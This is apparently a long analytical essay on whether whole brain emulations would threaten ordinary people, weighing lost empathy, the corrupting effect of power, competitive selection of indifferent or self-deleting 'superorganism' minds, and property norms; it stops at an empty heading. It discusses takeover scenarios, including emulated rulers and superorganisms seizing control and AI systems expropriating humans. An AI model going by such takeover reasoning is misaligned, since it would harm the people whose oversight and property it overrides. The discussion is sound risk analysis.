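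The sceptic who compared humanity to an endless party full of predictable guests thought an emulation would find people unbearably dull. Speed makes this more plausible. If an emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, a five-minute phone call would feel like about three and a half days to it, most of them spent waiting for the next syllable. It might well stop answering. But people who are bored at a party usually leave, and few of them attack the other guests. The sceptic stipulated that nobody could leave this party, whereas an emulation could easily stop talking to ordinary people. Boredom would make it withdraw, which is dangerous mainly if it also controls something people need.

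The sceptic also drew a comparison with insects, writing "I personally neither love nor hate individual insects" because "they are too far beneath me". This describes indifference well, since people kill huge numbers of insects without ill will. But the sceptic was thinking of emulations with greatly increased intelligence, and a copy of a schoolteacher that merely runs faster is no further above other people than the schoolteacher was.

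Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with insects. Somebody who remembered being an insect, and who believed that insects could reliably become human, would probably value insects far more than people now do, both for their own sake and for practical reasons. An emulation is in that position with ordinary people, because it remembers being one and any of them might later become an emulation, and perhaps a colleague.

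The sceptic doubted that the memory of being human would count for much. An enhanced mind might look back on being human as we would look back on being a newborn, if we could recall it, with dull senses and little worth remembering. Such a mind might also find ordinary people interchangeable. Another participant replied that some adults do treasure a childhood blanket or one particular goldfish. This participant also preferred that five-day-old babies not suffer, though they are much less intelligent than adults. The preference was mild for babies in general and much stronger for a specific baby. The sceptic attributed this to an evolved drive. An unedited emulation would have inherited that drive, so the explanation weakens the sceptic's case about such emulations.

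If concern is stronger for individuals than for a category, an emulation that lost touch with ordinary people could lose much of its concern for them even if its capacity for empathy were intact. Research by Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety also supports this. They found that empathy with people unlike oneself involves controlled mental processes as well as automatic ones, and that understanding such people requires overriding one's own perspective. Their results and Danziger's suggest that caring about people very different from oneself is possible but takes effort. An emulation would have to keep making that effort for people it seldom met, and it might have had no practice if sympathy had always come easily. This makes the argument from lost fellow feeling the most serious of the three, though it gives no reason to expect the loss in every emulation or by any particular time.

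### How "human" changes its meaning

The critic used all three senses of "human-like" in two sentences. They said an entity without bodily needs would not be human, which concerns how it is made, and would not want the same things as a human, which concerns how it behaves. They added that such an entity might lose all allegiance to humanity because it was no longer part of it, which concerns whether it is humane.

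An emulation would be made differently from ordinary people, but it doesn't follow that it would want different things, or that it would be hostile if it did. Someone with an artificial heart has an unusual body but wants much the same things as other people. A monk who fasts, owns nothing and has given up sex wants very different things from most people, and may be kinder than most of them.

The word "humanity" makes these steps easy to miss, because it can mean the human species, membership of that species, or kindness. Saying that someone has lost their humanity sounds like accusing them of cruelty, even if the speaker means only that they no longer belong to the species. The critic was talking about membership, while Dai's reply was about behaviour and kindness, so both could be right.

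The critic conceded only that exact simulations would probably want what real humans want. Humans sometimes want revenge, so optimists would be making a similar mistake if they took this concession to mean that emulations would be humane.

The argument from lost fellow feeling doesn't depend on any of this. It predicts that an emulation will stop being humane, which could happen without the emulation becoming less human in either of the other senses. People with ordinary brains and bodies often lose interest in those they never meet, so an emulation that did the same would still be behaving like a human.

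## The view that ordinary human faults and great power would be enough

Roger Dearnaley thinks an emulation could keep every human trait it started with and still endanger ordinary people. *3. Uploading* (2023) assumes the copy is accurate. Dearnaley thinks people are safe to live with largely because others can stop them, and he worries that an emulation might be a person nobody could stop.

### Having desires and caring about other people's

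Dearnaley argues that a person can have human values without being aligned with human values in general. He had seen writers on LessWrong assume otherwise, which he calls "flat out, dangerously false". Wanting food, safety and admiration for yourself is very different from wanting other people to have them. He observes that caring so much about what others want has its own name, "love", because it is unusual. Joseph Stalin, for example, had human desires, but they did not benefit his citizens.

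By his standard, a well-aligned agent would have no selfish desires and would want to survive only so that it could go on helping. Even extremely good parents fall short of that. He thinks most people, apart from the few percent who are psychopaths, have a working conscience and a sense of fairness. That makes them much better than a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that values only paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. But societies of such people have still needed locks and police.

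In 2026 Dearnaley made the same point, arguing that people aren't really aligned with one another. They are only good at forming alliances between rough equals, and things go badly once some become far more capable than the rest. A shopkeeper who cheats his customers risks losing them to another shop or meeting them in court. His emulation, running at 1,000 times human speed, could have plenty of time to prepare its answers to customers and judges. It could also back itself up, and perhaps merge with copies of itself that had learned different things. Dearnaley notes that police in many places already fail to solve most crimes short of murder, and they would presumably do worse against criminals like this.

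He adds that even a very moral person with such powers might become an autocrat who micromanages everyone's life. This ruler would care about his subjects and want them to do well, but they might still have good reason to fear him.

Dearnaley doesn't believe that an emulated dictator would be easy to satisfy with virtual palaces full of virtual servants, even though these would cost almost nothing. People also want security, obedience, the admiration of their peers, and good things for their relatives, some of whom would still be biological. Much of this means imposing on others. He says that dictators hardly ever retire to enjoy their palaces, partly because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. An emulated dictator's enemies would include other emulations. In his example, someone who upgraded their own emulation to an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against a Stalin who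 had reached 10,000. He considers emulation more dangerous than artificial intelligence, and thinks that well-aligned AI would have to come first to keep order.

All this is a convincing reason not to trust any emulation with unchecked power, but a weaker reason to expect hostility, because someone can be far from saintly and still leave other people alone. An emulation that kept 99% of a vast new fortune and shared the rest might make every ordinary person richer. Whether ordinary people would suffer depends on how a typical person treats those who can't resist.

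The argument also depends on the assumption that the emulations would hold the power. One of Dearnaley's readers pointed out that operators could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. In the same exchange, Dearnaley argued that advanced societies can't safely keep a large oppressed class, because a few angry people with technical skill can do enormous damage. If so, ordinary people might keep some bargaining power as long as they could cut the electricity to a data centre.

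### Safety in numbers

When an AI safety researcher proposed emulation as a route to alignment in 2025, a commenter similarly objected that a flawless copy of the wrong person would be as dangerous as any rogue AI. The commenter recalled past preachers who seemed suspiciously pleased that hell existed, and expected that at least one person alive today would build a hell and start sending people to it if given the power.

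The researcher replied that the plan was to emulate more than ten people. If some turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. If 3% of people are psychopaths, a random group of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least one, and a group of a hundred has about a 95% chance. But the chance that psychopaths form a majority of the hundred is negligible, so the larger group is much less likely to be controlled by a dangerous member.

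The arithmetic assumes that each person counts once. If the psychopath secretly made 10,000 copies of himself, the decent ninety-nine would be a small minority. They would also have to notice what he was doing before he gained a decisive lead. The norms they enforced might protect only themselves. Medieval nobles had laws and rough equality among themselves, but many treated their serfs badly. Under Dearnaley's restatement, something similar would happen, because emulations would be equal to one another but not to ordinary people.

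Another participant feared that people could run emulations on private servers and do anything they liked to them undetected. The participant argued that democracies are stable partly because their citizens could overthrow the government. Emulations on a private server couldn't, so governments would gradually stop defending them. Throughout history, large differences in power have led to abuse, and emulation would allow larger differences than ever.

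The researcher was unconvinced by this view, arguing that nobody can predict in detail what a world of emulations would be like, and that people would put a great deal of thought into planning it once the technology looked practical. But the researcher conceded elsewhere that humanity has a poor record, since it has laws against animal cruelty and still runs factory farms. Surveillance might be easier among emulations, but the possible abuses would be far larger.

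In the private-server example, the victims are emulations and the abusers could be biological people. But the reasoning about uprisings also applies to ordinary people. If emulations did most of the work and staffed the army and police, ordinary people could no longer strike or revolt effectively, and whoever governed would have less reason to look after them.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai said he would prefer a long pause in AI development, and that emulating carefully chosen people seemed "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier", partly because "power corrupts". He also worried that minds which thought for long enough about what to want might converge on selfish values, and he was scared of people doing terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. This is consistent with his 2013 defence of accurate copies, because a person could be copied accurately and still go wrong later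 when given that much power.

### When small differences in values become large

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry by applying a theory about AI to human beings. The theory, held by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by goals slightly different from human ones could be almost worthless. In his examples, where a single ingredient is missing, minds that could not feel bored might replay one perfect experience for ever, and a flourishing civilisation without consciousness would have nobody to enjoy it.

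Writers on AI risk defend this view with an argument they call extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values can lead to the same choice in nearly every daily situation, because daily life offers a limited range of options. Someone with enormous power can search a much wider range for whatever scores highest by their own values, and in that range the two sets may lead to entirely different choices.

Suppose Ann values only pleasure, p, and Ben values pleasure and variety together, as p × v, so that a life lacking either one is worthless to him. Resources are limited, so p + v = 10. In everyday life, with both at around 5, Ann and Ben agree that a bit more pleasure would be good. If Ben ran the world, he would choose 5 of each, which is worth 25 to him. If Ann ran it, she would choose p = 10 and v = 0, which is worth nothing to Ben. She would choose this because she doesn't care about variety, not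 because she wants to hurt him.

Carlsmith asks why this should be true only of machines. Some of his friends would be content to spend their lives in an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning they would ruin the future if they controlled it. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Most people also favour themselves and their families, which sets them against one another even when their desires are similar.

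In Carlsmith's view, nobody has defended the optimists' convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. An engineer's false beliefs about bridges are eventually exposed when a bridge falls down, but if there are no moral facts, nothing comparable corrects someone whose values drift in a strange direction. So if small differences in values are disastrous, most humans are paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view.

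He doesn't accept this conclusion. He points out that somebody who fully believed the argument could trust nobody else with power, nor even their own later self after reading a book or falling in love. He thinks "tons of humans" would do far better than a paperclip maximiser at not killing everyone and at making the future a good place to live.

In the example of Ann and Ben, the outcome depends heavily on Ann's exact tastes. If she has a slight taste for variety, a tenth as strong as her taste for pleasure, and gets less out of each extra unit of either, so that she maximises ln p + 0.1 ln v, she chooses about 9.1 of pleasure and 0.9 of variety. That is worth roughly 8.3 to Ben, a third of the best he could get, so he would be right to complain, but his world would not have lost all its value.

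Carlsmith cites a similar objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who notes that Yudkowsky's examples are a very specific kind of small difference, in which one ingredient is missing entirely. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. An accurate emulation has an even better starting point, because it inherits every ingredient of its original's values. People usually differ in how much weight they give to fairness, pleasure or family, and few give no weight at all to one of these.

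Carlsmith concludes that the problem is largely about the balance of power. People have never had identical values, but they live together with the help of laws, checks and shared norms, and with "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what their neighbours would do as dictators. He warns that you will probably fare badly even among many powerful agents if all of them are indifferent to you, so some of those who care about you must be strong enough to protect you.

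One of his readers objected that the argument would apply equally to every birth, since each one adds a person with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet hardly anyone would be better off, even in selfish terms, on an Earth of 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Newcomers also bring trade and ideas. The reader made an exception for newcomers who are warlike, who don't integrate, or who form a natural coalition against everyone else. Emulations who lived mostly among themselves at high speed could easily fit the last two descriptions.

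*The IABIED statement is not literally true* responds to the claim in a book's title that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Its author thinks that some friends are so intelligent and so good at teamwork that billions of emulations of them, running at 100 times human speed, would probably soon surpass humanity in every capacity, and that this could happen without everybody dying. That may well be true of these friends, but the author has known them only as equals, and Dearnaley argues that people behave differently when they are not equals.

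### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tested whether power changes people by giving a little of it to some volunteers and not to others. In a common method, described in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, one group writes about 200 words on a time when they controlled or influenced other people. The other group writes about a time when somebody controlled them. Volunteers are assigned to the groups at random, so any difference between the groups afterwards can't be due to the kind of person who seeks power.

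In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues used this method with 42 undergraduates. The students then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, and who emailed the friend to say it was "marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way to know. Those who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the friend would see the sarcasm. The difference was large, at 0.77 standard deviations. When researchers at about twenty sites repeated the experiment with 2,969 people, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

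In another of Galinsky's experiments, participants drew the letter E on their foreheads so that researchers could see whether they oriented it for themselves or for someone facing them. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and adapted it for online volunteers in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), so the data are compatible with no effect or with a modest effect in either direction.

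The evidence on whether power reduces empathy is mixed. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed attempt in 2025 to reproduce a result about power and concern for others. The 136 participants made to feel powerful did not differ significantly from the 129 made to feel powerless. But Luo and Schnall (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, reported five studies in which powerful participants had less empathy for other people's pain, by an amount that depended on their personality. These results come from a conference poster and would be more persuasive if other laboratories reproduced them. A review, *On power and its corrupting effects*, also links power to stereotyping, distrust and ignoring advice. If those links are real, a powerful emulation might do harm through bad judgement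 even if its intentions stayed much the same.

Ordinary people would care most about whether powerful emulations helped or harmed them. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results on helping, giving and cooperation from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. On average, making people feel powerful had no reliable effect. But participants made to feel powerful were more generous by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see what they did, and less generous by 0.37 when nobody could. The confidence interval for the 0.37 decrease, −0.76 to 0.02, just includes zero.

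The numbers are striking, but they come from only 10 results for visible behaviour and 13 for hidden behaviour. Several entries in the data table also list an effect with a confidence interval of the opposite sign, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

None of these volunteers had much power. Remembering a stint as team captain is very different from commanding an army, and it may not even make people feel powerful. According to *Redefining power in social psychology*, an editorial, experimenters have lacked a validated way to measure how people feel when they gain or lose power. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* points out that experimenters also don't control how participants remember, and some ways of remembering could be good practice for the test that follows. So although the failed replications are strong evidence against the original results, they are only weak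 evidence about how power affects dictators.

### Wealth and unethical conduct

Wealth gives people more lasting power than an essay does. The best-known evidence that it makes them behave worse is Piff, Stancato and colleagues' *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012). In the first study, observers at a Californian junction rated the status of 274 cars on a five-point scale and noted which drivers cut in front of others. About 12% did, and drivers of higher-status cars did so more often. In a similar study of 152 cars at a pedestrian crossing, about 35% of drivers failed to stop for someone waiting to cross, and drivers of higher-status cars again did so more often. That second sample included only five cars in the lowest category and thirteen in the highest.

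In the laboratory, Piff and colleagues led some participants to feel high in status by asking them to compare themselves with people who had the least money and education. These participants took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar meant for children, while those who compared themselves with people who had the most took 0.60. In another study, a computer showed each participant five dice rolls that always added up to 12, so anyone who reported more was cheating. People who placed themselves higher on the social ladder cheated more. The researchers attributed part of the difference to their more favourable attitudes towards greed.

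These findings have not held up well. Jung and colleagues, in *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023), repeated both driving studies with larger samples and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* lists three replication attempts in total, two of which failed and one of which had mixed results.

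In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) tested 35 published claims about class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half of the claims replicated. Claims that upper-class people are more self-centred and lower-class people more attentive to others replicated comparatively poorly, and higher-class people seemed more oriented towards both themselves and others.

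The largest body of evidence points slightly the other way. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) describes an analysis of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants, in which people of higher class helped others slightly more. As with induced power, the effect depended on whether others were watching. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* gives the correlation as 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. Even the public correlation accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in how much people help.

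So the rich are apparently not much worse than anyone else, at least where they live under the same laws. But a wealthy driver who runs somebody over still has to deal with the police, and Dearnaley is worried about people who wouldn't have to.

### Rulers whom nobody could stop

Historical evidence is more useful here than laboratory evidence, but harder to interpret. Dearnaley says that almost no autocrats have been at all well aligned with their citizens' wellbeing, but admits that autocrats are "possibly a biased sample". Power might have made them worse, attracted people who were already ruthless, or revealed what many people would do if nobody stopped them.

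Autocrats could have a grim record just because of who is drawn to power, even if holding it changed nobody. If 3% of people are psychopaths, as supposed above, and they are ten times as likely as others to seek and win absolute power, they would make up nearly a quarter of all autocrats. The struggle for power probably also eliminates candidates who are unwilling to have their rivals killed.

Hereditary rulers are a useful comparison because most of them did not have to fight for their position. Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne in 1865 and governed with an elected parliament. During his reign, Belgium restricted child labour and extended the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, which was in effect his private property and had no parliament. His agents forced people to collect rubber, took their families hostage, and killed or mutilated many who resisted or brought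 too little. Estimates of the population loss run into the millions.

Leopold ruled both countries in the same years, so neither a change in his character nor the way he came to the throne can explain why he governed them so differently. His restraint in Belgium came largely from its institutions. There were other differences too. He had schemed to acquire the Congo, racism made it easy for him and his agents to discount the people who lived there, and he never visited it. These differences offer little reassurance, because a powerful emulation might also look down on ordinary people and deal with them only from a distance.

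Some rulers give up enormous power voluntarily. The Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305 and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast, which is roughly what Dearnaley says dictators don't do. But Diocletian had spent his last years in office persecuting Christians, so a ruler's willingness to retire is weak evidence of how he will behave before then.

### What would carry over to an emulation

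How much the attraction of power mattered would depend on how people got emulated. If emulation went to those who fought hardest to be first, the early emulations might be as unrepresentative as autocrats are. A lottery would produce emulations no worse than the public, though a few percent of the public are psychopaths.

The traits that power reveals in people would carry over most directly, because an accurate copy has its original's untested dispositions along with the familiar ones. We can't tell from a nurse's spotless record how she would treat patients if no one could ever dismiss or prosecute her. The findings about audiences suggest looking at what people do when they believe nobody is watching. They also suggest that secrecy would be dangerous, because an emulation running at high speed could do a great deal that no human observer would have time to see.

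The least certain part of this view is whether power would change an emulation's character. An accurate copy should respond to power as its original would have, but the experiments don't establish that brief feelings of power make people callous, and no one has ever held absolute power for centuries. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that emulation could preserve whole human minds for people to consult about future choices. A regime could therefore keep consulting its founder long after his body had died.

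Emulation would also free a ruler from needing other people, a need that has checked even the worst human rulers. Leopold depended on soldiers, clerks and shipping companies, and some of those who saw what was happening reported it. An emulated ruler could fill all those posts with copies of himself. The copies would share his scruples, if he had any, but also his blind spots, and nobody of a different temperament would be there to object.

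## The view that competition would favour emulations with inhuman values

Competition could cause some emulations' values to spread without anyone intending it, unlike a ruler who fills every post with copies of himself and so chooses whose values spread. As with the two variants of the nurse, employers would only have to copy some emulations more than others, even if no emulation ever changed its mind.

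### Copying until wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her husband and her paintings, while the copy would start with nothing, perhaps in debt for its hardware. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. She might keep agreeing to more copies until wages fell to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Many lawyers would refuse long before that, but one willing lawyer could supply the whole market, so their refusal would make little difference.

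Suppose there are ten equally good emulated contract lawyers, and the hardware to run each copy costs $2 an hour. Nine of them won't copy themselves for work that pays less than $30 an hour, but the tenth will do it for $3. The wage falls to about $3, and nearly all contract lawyers are now copies of the tenth. None of the original ten has changed, but the typical lawyer now thinks life is worth living on the $1 an hour left after paying for hardware.

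Hanson expected this process to favour people who value life even when it is hard or short, and who take a relaxed view of death. A copy that runs out of money loses its hardware, and emulations who see this as no worse than forgetting a drunken party will take more profitable risks than those who see it as dying. Competition would not favour copying for its own sake, because emulations who made copies just to have company would multiply for a while and then fall behind. In the long run, the winners would put their money wherever it earned most and give up "frills" that didn't pay.

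Helping ordinary people could be one of those frills. Suppose most emulations spend a little under 5% of their income on it, one in a million spends nothing, and all of them put the rest into making copies. The selfish lineage can then afford 105 copies for every 100 that the others can. The ratio of its members to everyone else starts at about 0.000001 and grows by a factor of 1.05 in each round of copying. The lineage makes up half the population when this ratio reaches 1, after ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05) rounds, or about 283. After 142 rounds it is still only one emulation in a thousand, so a survey of emulations' attitudes might well miss it. By round 377 it makes up 99% of the population, even though the other emulations are as generous as they were at the start.

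How long this would take depends on the length of a round. If the lineage can grow only as factories build new hardware, and the stock of hardware doubles once a month, 283 rounds take nearly 24 years. If employers reassign existing hardware at the end of every subjective day, and the lineage keeps its 5% advantage each time, a round takes 86 seconds at 1,000 times human speed, and all 283 take less than seven hours. Investors might not wait for this selection to happen, since Hanson points out that they would look from the start for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay their loans.

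Competition should reduce cruelty as well as kindness, because an emulation that spends money on making people suffer will have fewer copies than one that ignores them. The exception would be if someone found a way to profit from cruelty. The main danger from competition is therefore that emulations would become indifferent to people.

The example assumes that helping ordinary people brings no return. But as long as ordinary people are customers, lenders and voters, an emulation known for treating them well might get cheaper loans and more work, which could easily be worth more than 5% of its income. Kind emulations would be at a disadvantage only once ordinary people had little left to offer.

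### Which people employers would copy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out in detail what a world of cheap emulations might be like. He assumes that engineers can copy brains and speed them up, but don't understand them well enough to change them much. Most wages then go to copies of about 1,000 people, who are as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, religious, married and rarely anxious. They might work twelve hours of every subjective day, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task.

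These emulations are "recognizably human" in that they behave as humans do, but Hanson expects them to reject many values that people now hold dear. He thinks societies become more liberal as they get richer, so emulations on very low wages would return to something like the values of farming societies. They would care more about honour, hierarchy, religion and hard work, and less about sharing, leisure and variety. He adds that they would seem no stranger to us than we would seem to our ancestors.

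In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld uses Hanson's forecast to ask what emulations would care about. Some of his answers are encouraging. Clever people tend to be more cooperative and law-abiding, and fifty-year-olds support war less than younger people do. Most emulations would have no children, which might make them more compassionate. He cites research in which thinking about caring for children made people more biased against threatening outsiders.

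Other considerations, however, suggest that emulations might care less about others. Emulations in comfortable virtual surroundings might rarely suffer, and Oesterheld suspects that people who suffer less also care less about the suffering of others, though studies of patients who feel no pain gave this only mixed support. Overworked emulations on low wages would have little to give away. Hanson himself says that people with farming values are less bothered by violence towards foreigners, slaves and animals. If children adapted best to life as emulations, ruthless countries and psychopathic parents might be the most willing to have children scanned, and Oesterheld notes that psychopathic parents are more likely to have psychopathic children.

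He also suggests that emulations might come to see the copy clan (all the copies of one original) as what matters morally, much as some people will sacrifice individual animals to protect a species. An emulation that applied this principle consistently would think killing an ordinary person far worse than deleting one of its own million copies, because the person is a clan with only one member.

Oesterheld says that each of these arguments should shift our estimates by single percentage points at most. Even that may be too much, because the correlations come from ordinary populations and may not hold among the thousand most employable people on Earth.

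The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks the selection would produce emulations that pose no serious threat. In a review for Econlib (2016), he asks why employers who can choose anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who are content to serve. He says such emulations would be "heavily selected for docility". Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today. He expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive than present-day workers, but not so much that comparisons with humans become useless. In another post, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says they agree that competition would pick out the most productive minds, and that many of their other disagreements come from different views of what those minds would be like.

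Both could be right about different jobs. An employer who needs someone to check invoices may want Caplan's humble workaholic, but one who needs a negotiator or a general wants initiative. Emulations in those latter jobs would have the most opportunity to do harm. Docile emulations could also do harm if someone ordered them to.

### Minds that accept deletion

Shulman thinks competition would reward a willingness to accept deletion for the sake of a group, which is less common than docility. He calls a group of related emulations with this attitude a superorganism.

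A superorganism could raise its output severalfold by restarting workers at their best moment, and it could gain even more from training. It could start thousands of copies of one emulation, teach each of them differently, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Its lead would grow with every generation, particularly if rivals couldn't borrow its methods because they worked only on that one mind. A company that develops a brilliant emulation also needs the law to stop unlicensed copying, whereas the members of a superorganism would refrain from it because they shared the same aims.

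Shulman argues that the necessary attitudes already exist. He cites a 2009 survey about an imaginary teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. Someone who believes this may see deletion as the loss of a day's memories, provided a copy from the night before carries on. Others may think that deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier might. Even a woman who cared only about her own future would have a reason to spread the attitude. If she were about to become two copies and cared about both equally, she would want each to value the other as much as itself, and could arrange training for this.

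Emulations have to rent hardware, and Shulman expects employers to keep copying them until the rent takes up their whole wage. At that point, members of a superorganism who produced twice as much on the same machine could pay twice the rent, and self-concerned emulations could no longer afford to exist. A government could forbid superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be rich and powerful enough to overrule the countries that didn't. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless some worldwide authority prevented it.

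Such short-lived copies have no time to drift, so an inspector who compared the workers with their saved states would find almost no change. The population would still change, because lineages that refused to work this way would disappear.

Shulman uses an imaginary war to illustrate what such a population might be willing to do. One country consists of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death if they attacked, whereas superorganisms would be deleting and replacing a large number of copies, which they do every day. A population reduced by 90% needs about 3.3 doublings to recover, so if it could double every month, it would be back to its old size in less than four months.

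The members of these superorganisms need not be callous. Firefighters also risk their lives, and we don't conclude that they care little about other people's. But ordinary people would be living in both countries, and nobody could restore them from a file. They could die in huge numbers in a war whose losses the attacker regarded as fairly small.

Shulman expects superorganisms to increase the risk of permanent catastrophe from a takeover by a power with bad values, and to reduce the risk from uncontrolled competition. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger. Superorganisms would make it easier for a single power to take control of the world, because its soldiers and officials would never change sides. If that power had bad values, they might last for ever. But superorganisms could also keep agreements that human governments can't. For example, two that distrusted each other but wanted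 to ban a weapon could send out inspection teams containing members of both. They could allow the teams to send only short public messages, and regularly return the inspectors to their saved states so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. Enforcement like this could also stop a race in which each side had to adopt risky alterations to its own minds or lose to its rivals.

### Contracts instead of loyalty

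Hanson was unconvinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias, he observes that evolution and human history have produced much shared loyalty in small groups, such as families and firms, but far less in nations or the world. If sharing values were easy and very useful, large groups would presumably do more of it. Groups can also coordinate without sharing values, and may coordinate badly even when they do share them.

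He thinks Shulman underestimates the drawbacks as well. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, whatever a worker learns on the job is lost when that copy ends. If the workers live longer so that they can learn, they adapt to different tasks, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. Selecting for extreme loyalty could also damage other abilities, such as mental agility.

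Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't provide enough food, and farmers who used resources better drove out others, without anyone sharing a group's aims. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay. This would require some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than a superorganism would need.

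This is a strong reply to the idea that superorganisms would grow until they ran the world, but a weaker one to the idea that competition would spread unusual values, since Hanson's contracts also favour people who accept an early end when the money runs out. He also grants that all the workers in one kind of job might be copies of the same highly trained emulation and find it easier to agree on values.

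### What competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), as Shulman summarises it, Bostrom feared a more radical result, that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. Bostrom argued that an emulation might find it profitable to hand one mental task after another to specialised programs, until no part of what remained was a person. Play, art and joking may have spread among our ancestors partly because they showed health and intelligence. If emulations could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting an auditor test them, minds that spent time on such things would lose out to minds that only worked.

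Ordinary people would be of no use to an economy of this kind, but they would still take up land and energy. No hatred would be involved, and the economy might contain nobody capable of it.

Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* is much milder, mainly because he assumes that brains stay too complicated to redesign. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though their inclination towards art, sex or parenting might weaken. He expects the features that support social life to last longest, because they are the most deeply entrenched. Once engineers can take a mind apart and rebuild it, these protections no longer apply, and the period he is describing is over. Bostrom's forecast could therefore still come true afterwards.

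Robin Hanson has not become more optimistic about the long run. In his 2021 Overcoming Bias post *On Evolved Values*, he wrote that with enough further evolution, our descendants would probably know, directly and abstractly, that they simply valued having more descendants. He called this "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know".

### Ordinary people as retirees

Hanson's main reason for expecting ordinary people to survive the period of emulations doesn't depend on emulations being kind. In *If Uploads Come First*, he asked readers to imagine short people rising up and killing all the tall people. They could do it, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He advised letting emulations live, work and trade with ordinary people as much as possible, because violence is more common between groups that live apart.

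*The Age of Em* gives a later version of the argument, which Caplan quotes in full. Ordinary people start out owning everything the emulation economy grows from. They can no longer earn wages, but they can live on their investments, as retired people do now. Workers today don't kill retired people and take their property, partly because they know many of them personally, and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone depends on. Emulations who used the same banks, courts and markets as ordinary people would have the same reason to hold back.

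Workers also expect to retire one day, whereas no emulation expects to become a biological human. Hanson answers that emulations would retire too. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, that an emulation's useful career might last a subjective century, after which it would have to move to slower hardware. It would then live on its savings in a world run by much faster minds, as ordinary people would.

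In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the writer Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about AI systems that own property. He asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They could do it easily, but everyone would then wonder whose property would be taken next, and people who expect to lose what they own have little reason to work. Assadi says that when the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

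The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could take only from owners who do no useful work, which wouldn't frighten anyone who was still useful. Assadi replied that each generation of AI would eventually become obsolete too, so it would not want a rule under which the useless lose everything. His reply is even stronger for emulations, if Hanson is right that they would all have to retire.

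But emulations could take property only from people with biological bodies, and then retired emulations would have no reason to think they were next. When Hanson wrote in *Retiring Humans* on Overcoming Bias that many people overlook the economic reasons for respecting property, a commenter replied that machines could easily tell humans from themselves and act together against them.

When Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1541, it took land that some of them had held for centuries. Other landowners didn't conclude that the law of property had ended, and many of them bought the land. Only monasteries had lost their property, so other landowners could treat the seizure as an exception. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, took property from nearly everyone who had any, so the collapse in Russia is weak evidence of what would follow if emulations singled out one group.

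### An economy that doubles every month

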